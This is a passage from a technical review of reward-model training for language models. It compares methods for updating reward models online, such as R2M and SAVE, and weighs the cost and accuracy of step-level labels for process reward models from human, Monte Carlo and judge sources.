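Reweighting also requires the developer to know how likely the initial policy was to write each labelled answer, which rules out most public data. And if the policy starts producing a kind of answer that resembles none of the labelled ones, reweighting the labels can't provide information about whether those new answers are good.

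### R2M: giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

Retraining a whole reward model many times can be slow. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that instead updates a small part of the reward model at every training step. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, or internal representations. The team found that in deeper layers, these states were more similar for two answers with the same preference label than for two with different labels. The states therefore seem to contain some information about quality, and they change as the policy changes.

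R2M adds a cross-attention module that uses the reward model's internal summary of the answer to pick out relevant parts of the policy's hidden states and build a second summary from them. The reward model's scoring layer receives a weighted mixture of the two summaries. At the start of training, the mixture contains only the original summary, and the second summary's weight increases over time.

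In R2M, Huang and colleagues train only the cross-attention module and the scoring layer after each policy update. If the policy and the reward model both have 4,096-dimensional hidden states, as 8-billion-parameter Llama models do, the module has about 34 million parameters, or 0.4% of the reward model. They describe the overhead as negligible, although R2M requires moving hidden states between the two models, which may run on different machines.

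The training labels come from the reward model itself. For each prompt, R2M treats the highest-scoring rollout as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, then applies the Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss term widens the differences between the scores of each prompt's rollouts, because late in training the policy's answers become so similar that their scores are nearly equal.

The following results come from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, and from summaries of Reddit posts. The chat figures include a correction for the judge's preference for long answers.

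| Reward model | Llama 3 8B, chat win rate | Pythia 2.8B, summary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Further training on labelled pairs before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Own labels, scoring layer only | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no training | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The hidden states seem to matter. When the team replaced them with random noise, the chat win rate was 25.4%, lower than with the fixed reward model. The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs also rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another.

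For R2M, Huang and colleagues derive upper limits on the reward error with and without hidden states. Each limit has one term for distribution shift and one for how poorly the reward model represents an answer. R2M reduces only the second term, and only if the combined hidden states resemble those of an ideal representation. The theorem therefore doesn't show that R2M reduces the error from distribution shift.

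### SAVE: labelling answers with the reward model's own scores

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, also train a reward model on its own scores, but they don't force every group of answers to contain a winner and a loser. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model that sees only the prompt and predicts the average score of the policy's answers to it. Each rollout then gets an advantage:

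a(x, y) = R(x, y) − V(x)

where R is the reward model's score and V the predicted average. Rollouts with an advantage of zero or more count as good, and the rest count as bad. The loss pushes the scores of good answers above V and those of bad answers below it. Separately, the team trains V to match the actual average score of the 16 rollouts for each prompt.

SAVE skips prompts whose rollouts all score on the same side of the baseline, V. It also ignores rollouts that score too close to V. At the start of training, a rollout must score at least 1.1 points above or below V to be used. This margin then shrinks to zero by the halfway point.

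In one example from the paper, the prompt asked for the topic of a passage, and two rollouts gave equally correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography". They scored 7.469 and 7.719, both above the baseline of 5.375, so SAVE counted both as good. A method that pairs the highest and lowest scores could treat one as better and so teach the reward model to prefer a certain wording.

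Wang and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and tested it on six benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. The table shows average accuracy after training with rollouts from two policies.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-3B policy | Qwen3-4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before updates | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on fixed labelled pairs | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Own highest score against own lowest | 76.0 | 76.1 |
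| SAVE with the group's actual average as baseline | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| SAVE with a policy that doesn't change | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |

The increase from 76.0 to 77.3 is the best result among six combinations of policy and reinforcement-learning algorithm. The other five ended between 76.4 and 76.8, barely above what more training on fixed pairs achieved. The experiments also used only two policies and one starting reward model, which is limited evidence for differences of less than a point.

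The fourth row is puzzling because the learned baseline is trained to predict the group average, yet using that average directly did serious damage. This is probably because some scores always fall below the actual average unless all are equal, so even in a group of 16 good answers, some count as bad. A learned baseline can be lower than all 16 scores. But the better it predicts the average, the more often it will also fall between the scores in such groups, so the method may depend on the baseline staying somewhat inaccurate.

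The updated reward model also trained better policies. With the Qwen3 policy, standard training with the original reward model gave a length-corrected win rate of 51.7% on AlpacaEval 2. Updating the reward model alongside the policy raised it to 53.3%, and training a new policy with the final reward model raised it to 54.2%. On Arena-Hard, a harder chat test, the three win rates were 30.2%, 33.5% and 33.9%. However, the policy had scored 31.9% before any reinforcement learning, so part of the gain only made up for the drop caused by standard training. For the weaker Qwen2.5 policy, the three win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 16.3%, 17.9% and 20.2%.

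The new policies trained with the final reward model did best on these measures, even though that reward model presumably stayed fixed during their training. This suggests that SAVE helps mainly by producing a better reward model overall, rather than by keeping it matched to one policy.

Wang and colleagues also reran R2M and found smaller benefits than Huang and colleagues had reported. R2M raised the length-corrected win rate from 51.7% to 52.0% for one policy and from 16.3% to 17.5% for the other, but the second policy's uncorrected win rate fell from 24.4% to 21.1%. The rerun isn't conclusive, because it used different models and came from a competing team, but it shows that the larger gains reported originally may not carry over to other setups.

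The main differences between the five approaches are as follows.

| Approach | What gets new labels | What the developer retrains | Main added cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh human labels | A sample of current rollouts | The whole reward model | People's time and delays | Annotators' shortcuts |
| Selective human labels | The most informative rollouts | The whole reward model | Fewer labels, plus selection | Confident mistakes |
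| Importance weighting | Nothing | The whole reward model | 19% more time in one test | Long answers, large shifts |
| R2M | Highest- and lowest-scoring rollouts, by the model's own scores | Cross-attention module and scoring layer | Access to the policy's hidden states | Mistakes in its own scores |
| SAVE | Rollouts far enough from the baseline, by the model's own scores | The whole reward model and the baseline | 12% more time and 24% more memory in one test | Mistakes in its own scores |

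### Whether a reward model can correct itself

R2M and SAVE train the reward model on its own scores, which may only reinforce its mistakes. If the model scores a bad answer 0.5 points above a good one, it labels the bad answer as better, and training on that label with the Bradley-Terry loss widens the gap.

More rollouts don't necessarily help. Suppose a reward model scores answers as

r = quality + b · length

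where b is positive although length has no value. Its labels will favour the longer answer whenever the difference in length outweighs the difference in quality. If the developer trains a new model of the same form on those labels, the old formula already ranks every pair "correctly". Training can enlarge all the scores, but with enough pairs it has no reason to change the balance between quality and length. The bias survives however many rollouts the developer adds.

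Self-training can still correct random errors. If a reward model misjudges a few answers of a familiar kind but gets most of them right, training on all its labels may correct the exceptions. Unlike an ordinary reward model, R2M also uses the policy's hidden states, which may reflect differences that the original summary of the answer misses. Neither mechanism helps if the reward model and the policy make the same mistake.

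Both methods improved accuracy on labels that the reward models hadn't produced, which is the best reply to the objection. R2M raised accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs by five or six points, and SAVE improved results on all six of its benchmarks with the Qwen3 policy. Pure self-confirmation would not produce these gains, so some of the errors must have been correctable. The method of self-labelling also matters, since a control in the SAVE experiments that paired the highest and lowest scores gained almost nothing. Removing SAVE's filter lowered average accuracy from 77.3 to 76.6 with one policy and from 76.7 to 76.5 with the other.

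But the same experiments show that these updates can hurt performance. SAVE's reward model lost about seven points when the group average was the baseline. When Huang and colleagues updated only the scoring layer on its own labels, the summary win rate fell from 75.3% to 66.9%. Ackermann and colleagues tested a related method that samples ten answers, groups those with the same meaning and prefers an answer from the largest group. With the smaller policy, this method won 57.1% of summary comparisons, while a fixed reward model won 62.9%. With the larger policy, the figures were 72.8% and 80.5%.

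Some of the other evidence for self-training is weaker than it appears. Huang and colleagues cite R2M's higher rewards during training as a sign of reliable scoring, but a reward model that was reinforcing its own errors could also give higher rewards. Wang and colleagues prove that training the policy produces examples that are hard for the reward model, but their proof assumes, among other things, that the loss on self-made labels rises as the reward model's true errors grow. That is close to assuming the point in dispute, that self-made labels reveal those errors.

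Neither the benchmarks nor the automatic judges directly measure whether the reward models stayed accurate on the current policy's answers. The benchmarks consist mostly of other models' answers, and the judges may favor the same style as the reward models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human preference studies would give stronger evidence. For about $750, a developer could have people compare 1,000 pairs of rollouts from late in training and score the same pairs with the reward model from before and after the updates. Checking the scores against people's choices would show whether the updates had corrected mistakes or only made the reward model more confident.

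## What it costs to label every step

The methods covered so far update a reward model using labels for whole answers. A process reward model (PRM) is usually trained on labels for each step, so every round of labelling needs roughly as many labels per answer as the answer has steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists three common sources of these labels: human annotators, continuations that a model samples from each step, and automated judges. Implicit reward models don't need step labels, as *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) explains, but other PRMs do.

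### Where one step ends and the next begins

The developer has to choose where each step ends. Before collecting any labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on a new line. They trained it on correctly answered examples in that format, and the training was meant to change only the layout. Other developers pay to have a language model split finished answers by meaning. Labelling each token would avoid the choice, since tokens already have clear boundaries, but Cui and colleagues point out that this would cost too much.

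The choice of which unit of text to label can change the number of labels by a factor of more than 100. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected about a million solutions to mathematics problems from two Qwen models. The solutions averaged 8.845 steps and 625 tokens. The paragraph and sentence counts in the next table are hypothetical.

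| Unit | Labels per answer | Labels for 50,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 4 | 200,000 |
| Step, as Duan and colleagues counted them | 8.8 | 442,000 |
| Sentence | 30 | 1.5 million |
| Token | 625 | 31 million |

Human labelling time grows more slowly than the number of steps, because the annotator reads the same text however the developer divides it. Longer steps are cheaper to label, but their labels are less informative. If a paragraph with four sound sentences and one error is labelled as a single step, the negative label covers all five sentences.

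Developers can also save labels by stopping at the first error. Lightman et al. and Duan et al. both do this, because it is hard to say what would make a later step correct once a solution has gone wrong. If a wrong solution has nine steps and the first error is equally likely to fall on any of them, labelers need to label five steps on average instead of nine.

Stopping at the first error also makes step labels less expensive relative to outcome labels than their number suggests. Without an answer key, an annotator has to find a mistake to show that a solution is wrong. Lightman and colleagues therefore argue that judging the whole solution and locating its first error take similar amounts of human work. Multiplying the price of an outcome label by the number of steps in the cost formula would count the same reading several times. Step labels add the most cost where a verifier can check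 the final answer, because the outcome label is then almost free.

### PRM800K, the main human dataset

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, released PRM800K, a widely used set of human step labels for competition-style mathematics problems. Annotators saw each problem, its correct final answer and a solution from a version of GPT-4, but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method. They marked each step of the GPT-4 solution as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases.

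The full dataset contains 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, or about 10.7 per solution. The team excluded labels collected for quality control and labels on steps that annotators couldn't finish judging. That removed roughly a quarter of the labels, leaving about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions for training.

To qualify for the main phase, annotators had to label 30 test problems and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The team then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each batch. It removed annotators whose work became too poor and used common mistakes to improve the training material. These checks add to the cost of a usable label, as they do for comparisons of whole answers.

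The first phase of labeling wasted a lot of the annotators' time. They judged several alternative versions of each step and could write their own if all were bad. Many alternatives were repetitive, and some solutions went on for many reasonable steps that made little progress. This phase produced only about 5% of the training data. In the second phase, the team generated whole solutions in advance and ended each task at the first step labeled negative.

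The second phase also used active learning. The team sampled many solutions per problem, scored them with its current PRM and sent annotators those with high scores but wrong final answers, since the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each. The team did this ten times and retrained the PRM on all the labels between batches. Only 13% of the solutions in this phase ended in a correct answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct, so the data still contained plenty of positive examples.

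Lightman and colleagues estimate that carefully choosing which solutions to label makes each label about 2.6 times as useful. Testing this directly with human labels was too expensive, so they used their largest PRM to label data for smaller ones. They kept the selection model fixed, because retraining it during collection made the process unstable and didn't improve the results. The estimate therefore supports careful selection, but it is weaker evidence for the repeated retraining used for PRM800K, which is closer to what online reinforcement learning would need.

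All the solutions in PRM800K came from one fixed model, which the team did not train with reinforcement learning. Its cost is therefore that of collecting one large set of labels. The PRIME paper's argument is about a policy that keeps changing and may need new labels throughout training.

### Human labels inside the training loop

The size of that continuing purchase can be estimated by combining PRM800K's label density with the settings of the main PRIME run, which lasted 592 training steps. At 1,024 answers per training step, the policy wrote

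592 × 1,024 = 606,208 answers.

Labelling every step of PRIME's responses would take about 6.5 million labels, at 10.7 per response, which is six times as many as PRM800K contains. This figure is illustrative, because the two projects used different models and problems. It also doesn't account for PRIME's filter, which drops prompts that are too easy or too hard for the policy. If the filter removed half the prompts, the total would be about 3.2 million.

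If an annotator needs 10 seconds per step, the 6.5 million labels would take 18,000 hours and cost $270,000 at $15 an hour or $900,000 at $50. Either sum fits within the data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million that Lambert attributes to large companies, but exceeds those of most academic groups.

Labeling speed is a bigger obstacle than money. Each training step in the PRIME runs took 680 seconds and would have needed almost 11,000 labels, or 30 hours of human work. To avoid delaying training, about 160 annotators would have to work at once, day and night, for nearly five days. Screening or second opinions would add to that number. Cui and colleagues are right to call fresh human step labels infeasible in this setting.

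Humans can't label every rollout without pausing training, but a developer could label a sample of them instead. Labelling 5% would require about 324,000 labels and cost $13,500 under the cheaper assumption. The developer could collect the labels in a few batches between periods of training, as Ziegler and colleagues recommended for whole answers. However, 5% may or may not be enough to keep a PRM accurate, because errors can take many more forms in individual steps than in whole answers.

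### Monte Carlo labels

Automatic labels remove the human delay, and much of the research on PRMs has tried to make these labels reliable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation the central challenge for these models. The best-known method, from *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), judges a step by how often a model can reach the right answer from it. Estimates made by random sampling in this way are called Monte Carlo estimates.

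The procedure for one solution is as follows:

1. Split the solution into steps.
2. Give a language model, the "completer", the problem and the solution up to the end of step i.
3. Sample N continuations, each running to a final answer.
4. Compare each final answer with the answer key.
5. Turn the results into a label for step i, then repeat for the next step.

A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, while a hard label is 1 if any of them do and 0 otherwise. If three of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Wang, Li and colleagues used eight continuations from a 7-billion-parameter completer and labelled about 440,000 solutions. They trained their PRM on hard labels, partly because these fit an ordinary language-model training pipeline.

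To estimate the cost, let S be the number of steps, N the number of continuations per step and R the number of tokens in a full answer. A continuation from an early step has to write most of the answer, while one from a late step writes little, so Duan and colleagues assume an average length of R/2. The number of generated tokens per answer is then

S × N × R/2

With 8.845 steps (S), eight continuations per step (N) and a 625-token answer, labelling one answer takes about 22,100 tokens, or 35 times the answer's length. This example combines *Math-Shepherd*'s procedure with the length of Qwen's answers, so it is illustrative too. The estimate is slightly too high because the last step needs no continuations; the verifier can check the answer directly. If all steps are equally long, the exact multiple is N(S − 1)/2, or about 31.

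Dividing the formula by R gives a multiple of SN/2, so longer answers cost relatively more to label only if they have more steps. The multiple is 120 for 30 steps and 2,500 for a label on every token of a 625-token answer.

The PRIME paper's estimate of about ten times as many rollouts agrees with this calculation if it refers to the continuations for each step. For a whole answer, it would be too low by a factor of three or more.

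Monte Carlo labels are still much cheaper than human ones. A human label that takes 10 seconds costs about 4 cents at $15 an hour. A Monte Carlo label takes about 2,500 generated tokens, which would cost the same only at about $17 per million tokens, and running a small open model costs far less than that. Wang, Li and colleagues also say their method costs significantly less than human annotation, but warn that its computing demands could limit its use.

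Generating the rollouts took 282 of the 680 seconds in each PRIME training step. If continuations ran at the same speed on the same machines, labelling every rollout would add almost 10,000 seconds to each step, which would then take nearly three hours instead of 11 minutes. The whole run would take 73 days instead of less than five. Because the continuations are independent, a developer could shorten the run by using more machines, but would still use about 16 times as much machine time. Labelling a random 5% of rollouts would add only about 500 seconds to each step, making it 73% longer.

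The number of continuations also limits the precision of the labels. If the true chance of success from a step is 50%, a soft label from eight continuations has a standard error of about 0.18. Halving that error takes 32 continuations per step, or about 88,000 tokens per answer. Hard labels can need fewer continuations because the developer can stop at the first success, which takes two continuations on average at a 50% chance of success. Only steps from which the completer fails repeatedly need all eight.

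Monte Carlo labels can also go out of date when the policy changes. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) notes that they are often noisy and depend heavily on the model that writes the continuations. If an early policy succeeds from a certain step in one of eight attempts and a later policy succeeds from the same step in six, the soft label rises from 0.125 to 0.75. A human label for whether that step is correct would still be valid. If a developer wants labels that reflect the current policy's chances of success, even old answers need new continuations, which increases U in the cost formula.

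A PRM trained only once can still be useful. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy against a fixed PRM and raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 28.6% to 33.0%. Training against an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%. But after training with the PRM, using the PRM to choose among the policy's answers was less accurate on a MATH subset than taking the most common answer (41.1% against 42.3%). Wang, Li and colleagues suspect that the original reward model was no longer good enough for the improved policy.

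### Finding the first error with fewer checks

A developer who needs only the position of the first error doesn't have to check every step. Binary search starts in the middle of a wrong solution. If some continuations from that point reach the right answer, the first error probably comes later. If none do, it has probably already happened. Each check rules out about half the remaining steps.

For nine steps, the search takes about 3.2 checks on average. With eight continuations per check, it generates roughly 8,000 tokens, or 13 times the length of the answer instead of 35. The savings grow with the number of steps. A 64-step solution needs six checks instead of 64, so the multiple falls from 256 to 24. Solutions with correct final answers need no search if the developer treats all their steps as correct, although some will have reached the answer by luck.

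The saving depends on the checks being right. If the first half of a solution is correct but the remaining problem is hard, all eight continuations may fail by chance, and the search will then look for an error in the half that has none. With a 20% chance of success per continuation, this happens about 17% of the time. Checking every step would give other results that could expose the mistake, but a binary search never returns to the half it has ruled out.

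### Reading labels from a model's probabilities

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, avoid most continuations altogether. They measure how much a step changes a language model's expectation of the right answer compared with its expectation of wrong ones. For problem q, step s, correct answer A and M wrong answers Aₘ, the score is

[log p(A | q, s) − log p(A | q)] − average over m of [log p(Aₘ | q, s) − log p(Aₘ | q)]

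If a step raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the probability of each wrong answer from 0.1 to 0.05, the score is 0.69 + 0.69, or about 1.4. The team used four wrong answers per problem and averaged the scores over four wordings of the prompt.

The method generated 98% fewer tokens and took 84% less time than generating eight Monte Carlo continuations per step. Token counts are an incomplete measure of computing time because they leave out the time the model spends reading each answer and calculating its probability.

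PRMs trained on these labels did better than those trained on Monte Carlo labels in the team's tests. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, the average F1 score (which combines accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions) rose from 27.7 to 34.6. That is still low, and the team didn't use the PRM in reinforcement learning. Like Monte Carlo labelling, the method requires a known answer, so both are cheapest in domains where a verifier already provides outcome rewards for free.

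### Language-model judges and selective labelling

A language-model judge can label steps without an answer key. Duan and colleagues asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, to analyse a solution one paragraph at a time and stop at the first error. Its responses averaged 1,920 tokens, which is three times the length of the solution and less than a tenth of what Monte Carlo labelling requires.

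This advantage shrinks when model size is taken into account. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a 32-billion-parameter judge uses about 4.6 times as much computation per token as a 7-billion-parameter completer. Judging an answer therefore takes about 14 times as much computation as writing it with a 7-billion-parameter policy, while Monte Carlo labelling takes 35 times as much. Judging still takes less computation than Monte Carlo labelling, but by a factor of 2.5 rather than 11.5.

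The team's own method, ActPRM, reduces the number of solutions the judge has to label. It adds several scoring layers to one PRM and trains them from different starting points, so their disagreement measures uncertainty. A solution goes to the judge if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average prediction's confidence is below 95% or the predictions differ by more than a set amount. The PRM trains only on the solutions the judge labels.

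In a test with 100,000 solutions, ActPRM used half the labels and matched the results of labelling everything. With the same number of labels, random selection scored 3.3 points lower on ProcessBench. ActPRM compared several uncertainty thresholds on the same benchmark, which may have inflated the best one's score, but most of the other settings also beat random selection.

The team then applied ActPRM to more than a million new solutions and sent 53% of them to the judge. The totals below come from the team's cost formulas and include both stages of labelling. All four models have about 7 billion parameters.

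| Training data | Solutions labelled | Source of labels | Generated tokens | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Monte Carlo only | 860,000 | Eight continuations per step | 19.0 billion | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 860,000 | Eight continuations per step and a judge | 20.7 billion | 73.5 |
| UniversalPRM | 690,000 | A judge with four prompts | 5.3 billion | 74.3 |
| ActPRM | 624,000 | A judge with one prompt | 1.2 billion | 75.0 |

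ActPRM used about 6% as many tokens as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and 23% as many as UniversalPRM, though the paper reports 20% for UniversalPRM. The low score in the first row comes more from errors in the Monte Carlo labels than from having too few labels.

ActPRM uses fewer labelling tokens than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM mainly because of its labelling method rather than active learning. Dropping the continuations cuts the tokens per solution by a factor of 12.5, while labelling fewer solutions cuts the total by a further factor of only 1.4. Having the judge label every solution in ActPRM's pool would have taken about 2.2 billion tokens, still far below Qwen's 20.7 billion.

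The totals are estimates that apply one set of average lengths to every dataset and treat tokens from models of different sizes as equal. They also leave out the tokens used to generate the solutions. For ActPRM's large pool, that was about 660 million, more than half as many as labelling used. This omission matters less in reinforcement learning, because the policy has to generate its rollouts anyway.

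Duan and colleagues also call step-level annotation "prohibitively expensive", but their own results weaken the claim. At 1,920 tokens per answer, a judge could label all 606,208 answers in the PRIME run for about 1.2 billion tokens, roughly as many as ActPRM's whole dataset took. Labelling only the uncertain half would take 0.6 billion. The policy's rollouts would take about 0.4 billion tokens at the same average length. Labelling would still be a large part of the computing budget, particularly with a judge bigger than the policy, but a group that can afford the training run could probably afford some version of it.

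### Models that write out their judgement

If a judge reads every rollout, its verdicts can serve as rewards, and the developer doesn't need to train a second model on them. A generative PRM works this way. It writes an analysis of each step before giving its verdict, whereas a discriminative PRM such as ActPRM outputs only a number.

Generative PRMs can need very few step labels because they build on reasoning skills that the language model already has. ThinkPRM, a generative PRM from 2025, was reportedly trained on only about 1% of the labels in PRM800K, or roughly 8,000. At 10 seconds per label, people could produce that many in about 22 hours. Some general reasoning models do well with only a prompt. In Duan and colleagues' tests, QwQ-32B scored 81.6 on ProcessBench, above ActPRM, which was trained on step labels.

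A generative PRM moves the computation from labelling to scoring, because it has to write an analysis of every rollout. If that analysis is as long as QwQ-32B's, scoring the PRIME run's rollouts would again take about 1.2 billion tokens, roughly as many as it took to label ActPRM's training data. A second run of the same length would take as many again, while a discriminative PRM would need no more labels if it remained accurate.

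That condition is less likely to hold when the policy changes a lot. If the developer had to send half the rollouts back to the judge to keep a discriminative PRM accurate, the PRM would save only half the judge's tokens and add its own training costs. A discriminative PRM therefore makes most sense when one set of labels can be used for several runs, and a generative one when the policy or task changes too often for labels to stay useful. The delay may also be tolerable if rollouts are slow to produce, as in the multi-turn tasks in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*.

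## How accurate step labels are and how far they transfer

Cheap step labels are useful only if they are accurate, and in online training they must stay accurate as the policy improves. Monte Carlo labels record how often sampled continuations from a step reach the right answer. They can be wrong about a step even with unlimited samples, because a model may recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one.

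### How the completing model affects the label

A Monte Carlo soft label estimates V_π(s), the probability that model π reaches the right answer from a partial solution s. The label therefore depends on both the step and the completer (the model π that writes the continuations).

Suppose a solution to 3(x − 2) = 12 contains the step 3x − 2 = 12, which should be 3x − 6 = 12. A weak model continuing from this step usually gets x = 14/3 and recovers in one of eight attempts, so the step gets a label of 0.125. A stronger model often checks its result against the original equation, finds the error and recovers in six of eight attempts, so the same step gets a label of 0.75.

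Hard labels mark a step correct if at least one of eight completions succeeds. If the weak model's true success rate from the wrong step is 1/8, it mislabels the step as correct 66% of the time, and the stronger model almost always does. A better completer therefore makes this label worse. But if a correct step in a difficult problem had the same two success rates, the weak model would mislabel it as wrong 34% of the time and the stronger model almost never would, so a better completer would improve the label.

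Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that training on Monte Carlo labels in effect produces a value model, which predicts eventual success, rather than a process reward model, which judges whether a step is correct.

Predictions of success can still be useful in reinforcement learning, because the change in V_π from before a step to after it measures how much the step helped the policy. If the weak model had a 4/8 chance of success before the algebra mistake, the mistake lowered that chance by 3/8. If the stronger model had a 7/8 chance, the mistake lowered it by only 1/8. Each figure is right for its own model, so such labels go out of date as the policy improves. Labels for whether a step is correct last longer, but they don't measure how much the step matters to the policy.

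### Which mistakes Monte Carlo labels contain

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with human labels on the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds the first wrong step. They used four completers with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and sampled eight continuations per step. They also had each completer attempt every question 16 times from the beginning and called its success rate its self-confidence.

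When the completer rarely solved a question, the labels tended to mark the first error too early, because the completer failed even after correct steps. Labels were more accurate on questions the completer usually solved. When they were wrong on those questions, they tended to mark the first error slightly too late, because the completer corrected the first mistake and failed only after more had accumulated.

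Ding and colleagues therefore label only solutions to questions that the completer usually solves. If the final answer is right, they accept every step without further sampling. If it is wrong, they sample continuations from each step and find the first one from which all continuations fail. The real error may be slightly earlier, so the two preceding steps get a soft label:

label = min(c / SC, 1)

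Here c is the success rate from the step and SC is the completer's self-confidence on the question. If a model succeeds 1/8 of the time both from the beginning and after a correct step, the label rises from 0.125 to 1. For the algebra mistake, with self-confidence of 4/8 for the weak model and 7/8 for the stronger one, the labels become 0.25 and 0.86. Dividing by self-confidence corrects labels that are low because the question is hard, but not labels that are high because the completer repaired an error.

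The method raised the F1 score on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1. A 1.5-billion-parameter completer produced labels using 6% of the inference compute of ordinary Monte Carlo labelling. With 101,000 samples from that completer, the process reward model (PRM) performed about as well as one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. With another 97,000 samples from two other completers, it outperformed the PRM trained on PRM800K.

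The restriction to questions that the completer usually solves is a drawback for online training, because a prompt the policy always answers correctly provides no outcome signal. The policy may need step labels most on harder prompts, where the labels are least reliable. A completer stronger than the policy would help with those prompts, but it would cost more to run and would reach the right answer despite more of the policy's errors.

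### Human, judge and Monte Carlo labels compared

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on different kinds of labels. For the most direct comparison, they labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by sampling eight continuations from each step and once by having a 72-billion-parameter language model judge the steps. They also trained PRMs on PRM800K and on the public *Math-Shepherd* data.

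The next table shows F1 scores for finding the first error, on ProcessBench as a whole and on two of its four parts, GSM8K (school word problems) and the much harder OlympiadBench. The last column shows average accuracy on seven other tests when the PRM picks one of eight answers to each problem.

| Training labels | Samples | ProcessBench | GSM8K part | OlympiadBench part | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
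| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* | 440,000 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 13.7 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.4 | 65.9% |
| Judge, same Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 39.4 | 65.3% |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 50.7 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for finding errors, even though they came only from the MATH problem set and the PRM trained on them had the fewest samples. Monte Carlo labels worked well on easy problems and badly on hard ones. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels located only 12.7% of first errors and accepted 41.3% of fully correct solutions. These results fit SCAN's finding that a completer often fails after correct steps when the problem is hard.

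The human labels also came with different problems and solutions, so their advantage may not be entirely due to accuracy. The comparison between the judge and Monte Carlo labels is cleaner, because both used the same solutions. (Duan and colleagues' cost comparison pairs the score of 28.9 with 860,000 samples, but in the Qwen results it belongs to the 440,000 *Math-Shepherd* samples.)

When the PRMs were used to choose among eight answers, their order was almost reversed, although the scores were close. None of them beat a simple majority vote, which was right 66.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps, which they found more often on harder problems. Choosing such a solution counts as a success in this test, so a PRM that penalises the faulty steps can score lower. On the ProcessBench solutions of this kind,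 the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* found the error in 3.8% of cases on average, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on PRM800K.

The best way to combine step scores also depended on the labels. PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels chose answers better with only the last step's score, while the others did better with the product or the minimum of all the scores. That makes sense if Monte Carlo labels train a model to predict eventual success, because the prediction after the last step is already based on the whole solution.

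Finding errors is probably the more relevant ability for online training on mathematics problems with known answers. A verifier can already identify solutions with the right final answer, so a PRM is useful mainly for what the verifier misses. Neither test measures how well a policy performs after training with the PRM.

The gap between human labels and the judge's labels also depends on the judge. When assessing ProcessBench solutions directly, the Qwen team's judge scored 61.2, while QwQ-32B, the judge Duan and colleagues used, scored 81.6. A PRM trained on 100,000 solutions labelled by QwQ-32B scored 67.3, compared with 46.5 for one trained on 860,000 solutions labelled by the weaker judge. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Training on human labels gave 56.5. The problems and solutions differed, but such a large gap suggests that a more accurate judge can help more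 than many times as many labels.

### Keeping only the labels that two methods agree on

Zhang and colleagues then tried *consensus filtering*, which keeps a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels place the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A PRM trained on them found errors much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

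The filter therefore reduced the amount of training data but not the cost of labelling. The team labelled every solution by both methods, then discarded about 1.5 solutions for each one kept. In this test, the judge's labels alone would have given a similar result without the need to generate any continuations. Since labelling usually costs far more than training a PRM, filtering is worth the money only if the developer already has one set of labels or if it improves accuracy enough to justify the cost.

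Filtering may have improved accuracy at a larger scale. The team labelled 3 million solutions, and about half passed the filter. Hard and soft labels worked about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. The team's final 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in the best-of-eight test, where it beat the majority vote. Ding and colleagues list its training set as 1.5 million samples. If that is right, Duan and colleagues' cost estimate, which assumes 860,000 solutions, is too low.

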